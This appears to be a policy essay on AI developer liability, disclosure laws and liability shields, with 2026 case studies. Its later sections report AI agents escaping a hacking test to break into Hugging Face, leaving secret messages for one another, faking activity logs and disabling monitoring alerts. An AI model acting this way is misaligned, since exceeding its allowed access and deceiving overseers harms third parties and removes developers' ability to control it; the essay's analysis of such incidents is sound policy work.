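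A declaration could make this inference easier. If the company's report named intrusions into hospital networks as a danger and described a filter against them, but the company then left the filter out, the attack would be the kind of accident the filter was meant to prevent. The hospital would still have to show that the criminal had used the model.

### The cost of being honest

Liability can discourage a company from looking for dangers, because a test result can prove that the company knew of a risk, help to prove causation and support punitive damages. Ramakrishnan compares this with lawsuits over toxic substances, where manufacturers have had similar reasons not to study their own products. He thinks strict liability makes part of the problem worse because it makes evidence of causation more damaging to a company, while removing the penalty that negligence law attaches to careless choices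 such as releasing model weights without a good reason.

Suppose the hospital has a 50% chance of winning $100 million if the company declared the danger and a 30% chance if it said nothing. The company's expected damages are $50 million if it declares and $30 million if it stays silent, so declaring raises its expected damages by $20 million. A declaration law with a maximum penalty of $1 million barely reduces the incentive to stay silent.

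One remedy is for courts to increase the damages when the company stayed silent. If *p* is the victim's chance of winning after a declaration and *r* is the chance after silence, multiplying the damages by at least *p*/*r* means silence is no longer cheaper. In this example, *p*/*r* is 50/30, or about 1.7. If silence cut the hospital's chance to 10%, the multiplier would have to be at least 5.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider something similar for harmful incidents. A developer found liable for an injury in court would pay extra if it had not discovered and disclosed the incident, or had not made reasonable efforts to do so. It could also owe more if it had not hired competent independent experts to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring them. These rules would penalise developers for failing to find out about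 problems as well as for hiding them, which matters because a company can't declare a problem it has avoided discovering.

He doubts that such changes would be enough, since extra damages mean little to a company that already faces bankruptcy. He thinks the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks, and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they have done so properly.

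## When does a declaration reduce a developer's liability?

An honest declaration can cost a developer money in court, so several legislators and policy writers have proposed giving developers protection from lawsuits if they publish safety documents or pass a private audit. None of the protections proposed for frontier AI has become law. If a protected developer doesn't pay for a loss, the loss falls on the professional who relied on the model, the business that bought it, the injured person or the taxpayer.

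### What following the rules proves

American courts generally treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may find it insufficient, because regulations tend to set a minimum and a careful company sometimes does more. Even if the example company had filed every report that SB 53 requires and followed its own framework, the hospital could still argue that a careful developer would have waited a month for the better filter. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safeguards, so a jury might not give compliance with it much weight.

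In a few areas, compliance protects a company more fully. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that many states have added defences for products that regulators approved or that met federal standards. Federal law can also pre-empt, or override, state injury claims.

Whether a medical device's approval protects its maker from lawsuits depends on what the regulator examined. The riskiest devices need approval, and the safety review took officials about 1,200 hours on average. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this approval barred an injured patient's claims under state law. Other devices reach the market through a "premarket notification" that they are substantially equivalent to an older device, which took officials about 20 hours to review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court let a patient sue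 over one of these devices because officials had checked only that it resembled an older one, not whether it was safe. By this reasoning, a licence might give an AI developer some protection, but registering or sending an authority a compute figure would not.

### Passing the loss to a user or a customer

Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker usually satisfies its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor rather than each patient. If the doctor ignores the warning, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but usually has none against the maker for failing to warn. The rule protects the maker only if its warning was adequate.

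A developer could make a similar argument about a model it sells to doctors or engineers, using its published test results as the warning. A clear notice to the doctor about the relevant failure would support this argument better than a long system card on a website. The argument would not work against the hospital in the running example, because the criminal was not an expert the developer could trust to protect others.

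Contracts can move losses to customers more directly. Software companies generally sell their products "as is" and disclaim liability in terms that customers can't negotiate, as Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. A developer can also require an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover the developer's losses. Suppose the firm that built the hospital's assistant has given the developer an indemnity, and the assistant injures a patient. The contract doesn't stop her from suing the developer, because she didn't sign it. If she wins $10 million, the firm must reimburse the developer, but a firm with only $2 million would leave the developer to pay the other $8 million.

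Ball suggests that AI systems could negotiate these contracts for each customer, with better terms for a florist than for a hospital. Developers would publish basic facts about training, security and test results so that customers could judge the risk, and would gain protection from tort claims (civil claims for injury or loss). A reader of the essay objected that the liability debate is mainly about injured strangers who have no contract with the developer. Ball would include terms to compensate them, but the developer and its customer have little reason to make those terms generous unless the law sets a minimum. Ball also accepts that contracts alone probably wouldn't deal with catastrophes.

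### Certificates in exchange for immunity

| Proposal | What the developer does | Protection | When protection fails | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's scheme | Passes a private audit each year | Immunity for misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or loss of certification | Proposal |
| SB 813, first draft (California, 2025) | Has its model certified | Immunity for injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct | Abandoned |
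| SB 813, as signed (2026) | May hire an auditor | None, though a court may consider the audit | Does not apply | Law |
| RISE Act (US Senate, 2025) | Publishes documentation | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or late updates | Not passed |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Publishes a safety protocol and a report | Immunity for catastrophes | Intent or recklessness | Not passed |

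In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses private bodies that write safety and security standards. A developer may choose one of these bodies, and if the developer passes the audit, nobody can sue it in tort over other people's misuse of its models. Ball compares AI with other foundational technologies. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, but an electricity company is liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire. He argues that because intelligence has so many uses, a court could find almost any misuse foreseeable.

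The shield therefore excludes harm from the developer's own use of a model. It would not have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation. Nor would it block claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws. But it does cover misuse like the attack on the hospital, so the hospital would have to prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence to recover anything from the developer. The engineers' advice to delay might be enough proof, though the company would reply that it had passed its audit.

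The comparison with the telephone is weak because a phone company can do little about what callers say, while Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He would rely on the private body to require that monitoring. Whether the hospital is safer would then depend on the quality of the standard, because the developer would no longer face the threat of a lawsuit over ordinary carelessness.

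California's SB 813 began as a broader version of this exchange. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there. Under the March 2025 draft, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and certification at the time of the injury would have been a defence to everything except intentional misconduct. According to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, the defence also covered businesses that used a certified model. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but keeps them on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

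The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. A victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This protected developers much less than it appears to, because a victim suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness.

By June 2026, the bill no longer contained even the presumption. The only provision of this kind described in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the staff analysis for a July hearing, is a new clause about audits as evidence. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026 without a liability shield. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a developer had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive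 of" a lawsuit over harm. The clause doesn't require the developer to have passed, so a victim could presumably use an unfavourable audit as evidence too.

The act gives the state until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and no developer has to hire one. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

### Documents in exchange for immunity

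Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would make an AI developer immune from civil claims over its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, used the product to serve a client. The developer would not need a certificate, but it would have to publish a model card and design specification, and give professionals clear documentation of the product's limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses. Congress Docket, a bill-summary site, reports that the developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

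According to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), the bill doesn't grant blanket immunity, and professionals remain responsible for their advice. But a professional's liability doesn't always replace the developer's. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses a stroke. If its documentation warned of that failure and the doctor ignored the warning, the patient can sue the doctor. If the doctor took every reasonable precaution and couldn't have spotted the error, the doctor isn't negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss.

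The developer would lose its immunity if it failed to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure that then caused harm. This condition is useful because it makes the declaration a continuing duty, but it seems to let a developer discover a failure on 1 March, warn doctors on 30 March, and keep its immunity for a patient injured on 20 March. The immunity would not block claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

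Lummis introduced the bill on 12 June 2025, and it was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have gone much further by protecting developers from liability for catastrophes. A developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report summarising its test results. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have contributed to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear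 weapon, or to have done something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

Under the size rule, a developer could owe less for a larger disaster. Suppose a model attacked hospitals on its own because its developer was careless but not reckless. If the attacks cost $900 million, the developer could be liable for all of it, but if they cost $1.1 billion, it would owe nothing. The bill would have let a developer with $20 billion in assets keep money it could have paid to victims, even if, as supporters might argue, liability would add little deterrence because a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer anyway.

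The developer would also have given up little for this protection. It could have redacted "proprietary information" from both documents, or skipped them if it foresaw no material difference in risk from a model it had already evaluated. Compliance with another state's substantially similar law would have counted as compliance, so a developer might have qualified for protection in Illinois with documents that California already required it to publish. The bill required the developer to have followed its protocol before release, which suggests that the developer could have stopped monitoring for misuse afterwards without losing protection.

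OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), but it never came to a vote. After several deadline extensions, the Senate sent it back to its assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The state enacted its compulsory audit law instead.

### Would a shield make developers more careful?

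Supporters of shields argue that companies need to know in advance what the law expects. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the early version of SB 813 for its predictability. Ball adds that without such a scheme, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first safety standards, based on whichever accidents reached court. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the bill, replied that a company can already argue in court that it followed a good private standard. That defense gives companies less certainty than immunity, but it leaves the court free to reject a bad standard.

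The most serious objection is that once a developer has its certificate, further precautions save it nothing in court. Suppose a filter that the certifier doesn't require costs $5 million and cuts the chance of the $100 million hospital attack from 20% to 5%. It prevents $15 million in expected harm, so it is worth building. Whether a company that cares only about money will build it depends on the hospital's chance of winning a lawsuit (ignoring, for simplicity, that the filter would also help the company's defence):

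| Legal rule | Hospital's chance of winning | Damages the filter saves, on average | Does the company build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 50% | $7.5 million | Yes |
| Weak presumption of due care | 40% | $6 million | Yes |
| Strong presumption of due care | 20% | $3 million | No |
| Full immunity | 0% | Nothing | No |

The company stops building the filter once the hospital's chance of winning falls below a third. A good certifier would require the filter, and might know about it before a court did. But no certifier can anticipate every danger, and under full immunity nobody else has a financial reason to make the developer look for the dangers the certifier misses.

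Certifiers also have reasons to be lenient. Developers choose and pay them, so a strict certifier could lose business. Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence. All of that certifier's clients would then lose their protection, which would discourage developers from choosing the laxest one. The threat is least credible against the biggest certifier, because revoking its licence over one developer's failure could expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

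California's final law allows certifiers to accept market-rate fees as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Even an investigator that doesn't sell certificates can find it difficult to be independent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

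A liability shield gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme, but it may not be the only one. Ball himself thinks a certificate's effect on reputation may matter more to developers than a normal government fine. The Senate committee's analysis suggests that trust from customers and government buyers might be enough incentive. California's voluntary scheme offers no immunity, so it will test whether companies join without it. Illinois avoided the need for an incentive by making audits compulsory.

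Smaller firms have a better claim to protection. Ball argues that a company releasing open weights can never control misuse as well as one that keeps its model on its own servers, so any negligence rule would work almost like strict liability for open developers. He would let specialised certifiers write standards for open developers and start-ups. However, the fixed cost of a yearly audit is hardest on small firms, and SB 3444 would have protected them only if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or spent over $100 million on compute.

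Victims most clearly lose out under Ball's scheme, because it limits their right to sue but has no fund to compensate them. Ball points out that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in American tort cases, and lawyers and administration take most of the rest. In a federal programme for people injured by vaccines, about 85% reaches the victims. That programme compensates people whose right to sue the manufacturer is limited, so the comparison is a good argument for adding a similar fund to Ball's scheme.

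### The terms that decide who pays

A presumption is safer than full immunity partly because it keeps the evidence available. If a certificate alone ends the case, a judge may dismiss it before the hospital's lawyers can ask for the company's internal test results. Under a presumption, the lawyers would normally see those results and could use them to show that the certifier had missed something. Ball considers a presumption workable, though he expects some companies would decline to join for such limited protection.

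A developer should also lose any protection it obtained with false information. Ball's exception for deceit covers a developer that lied, but may not cover one that sincerely reported "no significant hacking ability" after a careless test. SB 53 excuses a false statement only if it was both honest and reasonable, and a shield with the same condition would give the developer a reason to test properly before making the claim. SB 3444 expressly penalised false statements only in the certification that a developer had signed an agreement with a federal agency. To challenge the developer's protection over a false safety report, a victim would have had to argue that it didn't count as a report.

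A ceiling on the covered harm matters most for catastrophes. Ball suggests that the shield could stop at $500 million in property damage, or at a set number of deaths. Above that, the developer would have only a presumption in its favour, or no protection. This is the reverse of SB 3444, and it makes more sense because it preserves the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. The hospital would still bear its $100 million loss, however, and there would be disputes over losses near the ceiling. Ball notes that someone neutral would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

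### When the authority already knew

If a developer declared a danger and officials ignored it, victims who sued the government would usually fail. Federal law lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), victims of a fire on a passenger jet argued that aviation officials had certified the aircraft without properly checking it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, because deciding to spot-check manufacturers' work was a policy choice about how to use limited staff.

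The result can differ if officials skip a step the law requires. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the court allowed a suit by the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data the manufacturer had to submit.

California law is similar. Public bodies are generally immune from liability for failing to enforce a law or inspecting badly, but they can be liable for breaching a mandatory duty meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, so a victim could perhaps sue if the office never opened one. But the victim would have to show that reading the report would have prevented the harm, and the act doesn't say what the office must do after reviewing it. The EU must compensate people for damage its institutions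 cause, but only if they commit a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives individuals rights. That would be hard to prove if the Commission had merely chosen not to follow up a notice.

The more discretion a declaration law gives an authority, the less likely the authority is to be liable for doing nothing. A legislature could change this by requiring a specific response, such as a written assessment within 30 days of a notice, because a failure to provide it would be easy to prove.

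Political responsibility is easier to establish, but only if the public knows what officials were told. If officials received a confidential risk summary months before an attack, the public might never learn of it, which is another reason to publish a dated list of notices. Lawmakers have also tried to limit the state's blame in advance. SB 813 requires the state to announce prominently that its criteria for certifiers are not an endorsement of any AI system.

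California Senate Judiciary Committee staff noted that the first draft of SB 813 would probably have left the pedestrian's family with no one to sue. The developer and the car company would both have been immune. The family might have tried to sue the attorney general, who had designated the certifier, but he would probably have been immune too.

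## What have AI companies' declarations changed so far?

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so there is almost a year of evidence about what companies declare and what happens afterwards. As far as the public record shows, no company has paid a penalty for a false or missing declaration. When officials acted against a developer, they used other powers. The clearest effects came when OpenAI rated its own models as dangerous and then restricted access to them.

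| Case | Declaration | What followed | Did the declaration cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | "High" cyber risk | Restricted access, then an allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 | Largely, through OpenAI's own framework |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A published system card | Suspension at the government's demand | No sign of it |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | No incident report required; any earlier risk summary is confidential | Investigation, subpoena and lawsuit | No, though public assurances feature in the lawsuit |
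| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | "Critical" cyber risk | Paused work and restricted access | Partly; the attack probably mattered too |
| Anthropic's share prospectus, November 2026 | A warning that AI may soon speed up AI research dramatically | Little so far | Too early to tell |

### What companies published

Companies already wrote much of what SB 53 requires them to publish, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that their existing system cards could satisfy part of the act.

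*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind the act. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules.

California has so far trusted companies' declarations more than it has verified them. Singer and colleagues say some basic choices are still open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want the state to improve its ability to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One contributor to their report now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential filings. Another has moved to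 Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

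Several studies have scored companies' documents, but they date from December 2025, just before the act took effect, so they can show where companies started but not what the act changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, although the index changed some indicators and added companies between the two editions. Companies were particularly secretive about training compute, which the legal thresholds depend on.

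*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies on what they had promised to do. Scores for commitments to share evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it had committed to giving summaries to the public, government bodies, its staff and its board. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. All 12 companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. These gaps matter more now that California can enforce a company's framework, because the state can enforce only what the company has promised.

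*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the documentation of 50 models and found the largest gaps in the categories most important for safety. This method is cheap enough to repeat every year, which would help measure the act's effect. However, it checks whether a document covers a subject, not whether the information is true.

Companies can also withdraw promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 permits this if the company publishes and justifies the change. Competition is a strong enough motive that the act does not deserve all the blame. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026)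 attributed Anthropic's change in February to competition.

Companies' response to AB 2013, California's separate law on training data, is another reason to doubt that a duty to publish leads to useful information. OpenAI posted a short document of general statements, for example that it uses synthetic data. Google covered its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, in one brief statement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that companies can publish the required documents without providing the transparency legislators wanted.

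The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are confidential, so nobody outside government can judge them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. They recommend disclosing each model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safeguards, and how the company governs its use. This information would at least help officials decide what further questions to ask.

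### A cautious rating leads to an accusation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's published system for classifying dangerous capabilities. It was the first model OpenAI had launched with that rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

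The rating came with restrictions on access. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. It also reserved sensitive security work for vetted professionals, as Fortune (2026) reported. These restrictions presumably cost OpenAI some sales. But the framework predated SB 53, so OpenAI might well have imposed them without the act.

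The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required extra safeguards for models with a High cyber rating, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

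OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its proxy tests and its own experts suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had tried to clarify the wording in the system card.

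The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and does not appear to have announced any action over the launch since then.

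The declaration expanded what outsiders could contest. A small group could compare a published promise with a published rating and argue, without relying on a leak, that one of the world's largest AI companies had broken the law.

However, the accusation depended on OpenAI's cautious rating. If the company had rated the model below High, which it could probably have defended, the extra safeguards would not have been an issue. Other companies may conclude that they should rate borderline models lower or write vaguer frameworks. An authority could reduce this problem by treating precautionary ratings leniently while still requiring companies to keep the promises attached to them.

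The argument about wording also matters beyond this model, because if a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour at release, its promise binds it much less than readers would expect. A court might read unclear wording against the company that wrote it, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

### An attack that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

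California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". The attack had not killed or injured anyone. KQED adds that the act excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

The case is closer than Snow's answer suggests. A critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. About two weeks after Snow spoke, the evaluator METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The state would still have to argue that this deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could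 dispute.

OpenAI could have warned the state beforehand in a quarterly summary of internal-use risk. If it kept to the default schedule, it had sent at least one by July. The public can't find out whether that summary mentioned agents escaping from tests. Either the state had a warning and the attack happened anyway, or the summary missed a risk that soon led to what OpenAI called its most serious case of unwanted model behaviour.

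OpenAI let outside investigators in after the attack but limited their work. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the failure. METR's findings about the agents are valuable, but the investigation could not establish whether OpenAI had acted responsibly, and SB 53 gave nobody the right to demand a wider one.

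State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but unfinished. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the current rule, saying SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That principle is sensible for incidents like a stolen laptop, but it is harder to apply to models that break out of a test and attack another company.

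Governor Newsom has since proposed much stronger rules. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists recommendations he released on 18 November. The state would set minimum standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents, and officials could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to develop its own successors. A failure of disclosure therefore helped produce these proposals for direct control, none of which is law yet.

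### A lawsuit under older laws

OpenAI still faces serious legal trouble over the attack, but the trouble did not start with a missing SB 53 report. In a letter to the company on 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), attorneys general from several states complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September.

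Bonta then served a subpoena. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), he argued that developers must prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. His argument covers the internal work that SB 53 mostly leaves to companies' own judgement.

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI. The state wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's civil penalty offers neither remedy. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

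OpenAI's public statements are part of the case. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public by assuring people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also pointed out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Those warnings support his argument that the attack was foreseeable.

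The most revealing figure in the complaint came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The figure counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. After the July attack, KQED had written that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knew how often such incidents happened. OpenAI's disclosure to an office that could investigate and sue did more to answer that question than the state's incident-reporting rule did.

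The complaint seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 400 violations would total $1 million per defendant, equal to one maximum penalty under SB 53. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers who had received a misleading assurance, the figure would be $250 million.

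Bonta also uses OpenAI's recent disclosures against it. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

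A competitor might conclude from this that publishing less is safer, but that would also be risky, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed unauthorised access by their own agents since the attack, so fear of lawsuits has not stopped disclosure so far.

### A "Critical" model and restricted access

OpenAI's handling of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is the best example of a company giving a model a dangerous rating and also holding back its own work. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

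OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would receive the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

The danger seems to have been real. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It completed an unrequested attack on outside targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With the usual filters on, customers would face a lower risk.

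It is hard to say how much the declaration itself changed, because the framework called for stronger safeguards at higher levels whether or not OpenAI announced the rating. The right comparison is with a company that privately rated the model Critical and imposed the same limits. The announcement made the limits harder to drop quietly, since customers, journalists and officials now knew the reason for them.

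The attack on Hugging Face is another likely cause. It happened less than a month before the August announcement, and OpenAI was under pressure from several states. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had just lost control of hundreds of agents and might have done all this under any rating system.

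OpenAI went further than it had promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI's framework contained no commitment to alert anyone if a model reached the Critical level. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish risk results only by the time of release, so its early warning in August was largely voluntary. The next company to build such a model could wait until launch day to publish its results.

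### A model suspended after three days

The federal government intervened much more directly against Anthropic. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 for broad use and the related Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later Anthropic announced that the government had cited national security, and access to the models was suspended, as Faegre Drinker describes.

Anthropic had warned in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Officials may have read the card, but there is no public evidence that it prompted them to act.

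If the government used export-control powers, as some reports suggest, it needed neither a filing from Anthropic nor proof that the company had broken a promise. Publishing the risks did not protect Anthropic from suspension, nor would staying silent have done so. Within days, the order changed what the company could do, while months of declarations under SB 53 have not led to any comparable order.

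Such power is fast but hard to predict. President Trump had set up the voluntary review of new models only ten days before the suspension. According to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026), it was still uncertain in late July how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary.

The administration has since put more pressure on companies to report problems. In October the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force warned them that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. One of those leaders is to build an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and other failures. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Companies therefore face something like a declaration duty, without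 a legal definition of what they must report, by when, or what happens if they don't.

### The European Commission's first months with fines

The European Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a binding order against any developer of general-purpose models since its power to fine them took effect in August. It may have sent formal requests for information, but these can remain confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the notices it receives have led to any questions.

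Four months is too short to call this a failure. The Commission announced its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2025, about two years after it opened the case against the social network X. An obvious subject for an early question is the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters has linked to OpenAI's agents, according to Mission Local.

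### Telling investors

Anthropic made another kind of declaration in November, in its amended S-1, the registration document, including a prospectus for investors, that an American company files with the securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as thezvi reported. This means that AI might soon be speeding up the company's research dramatically.

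False statements to investors can cost far more than false safety filings:

| | False statement in a registration document | False statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue? | People who bought the shares, and the securities regulator | The attorney general |
| Does an honest mistake excuse the company? | Generally not, in a suit by buyers | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
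| What can the company owe? | The buyers' losses, up to the offering price | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Can directors be liable? | Yes, unless they investigated reasonably | The civil penalty applies to the developer |

The buyers' claim comes from section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers both false statements and material omissions that make the document misleading. Suppose a company sells $20 billion of shares and omits a known safety failure from the document. If the shares fall by 10% when the failure becomes public, the buyers lose $2 billion, 2,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The directors and the banks selling the shares therefore have good reason to question what the engineers tell them.

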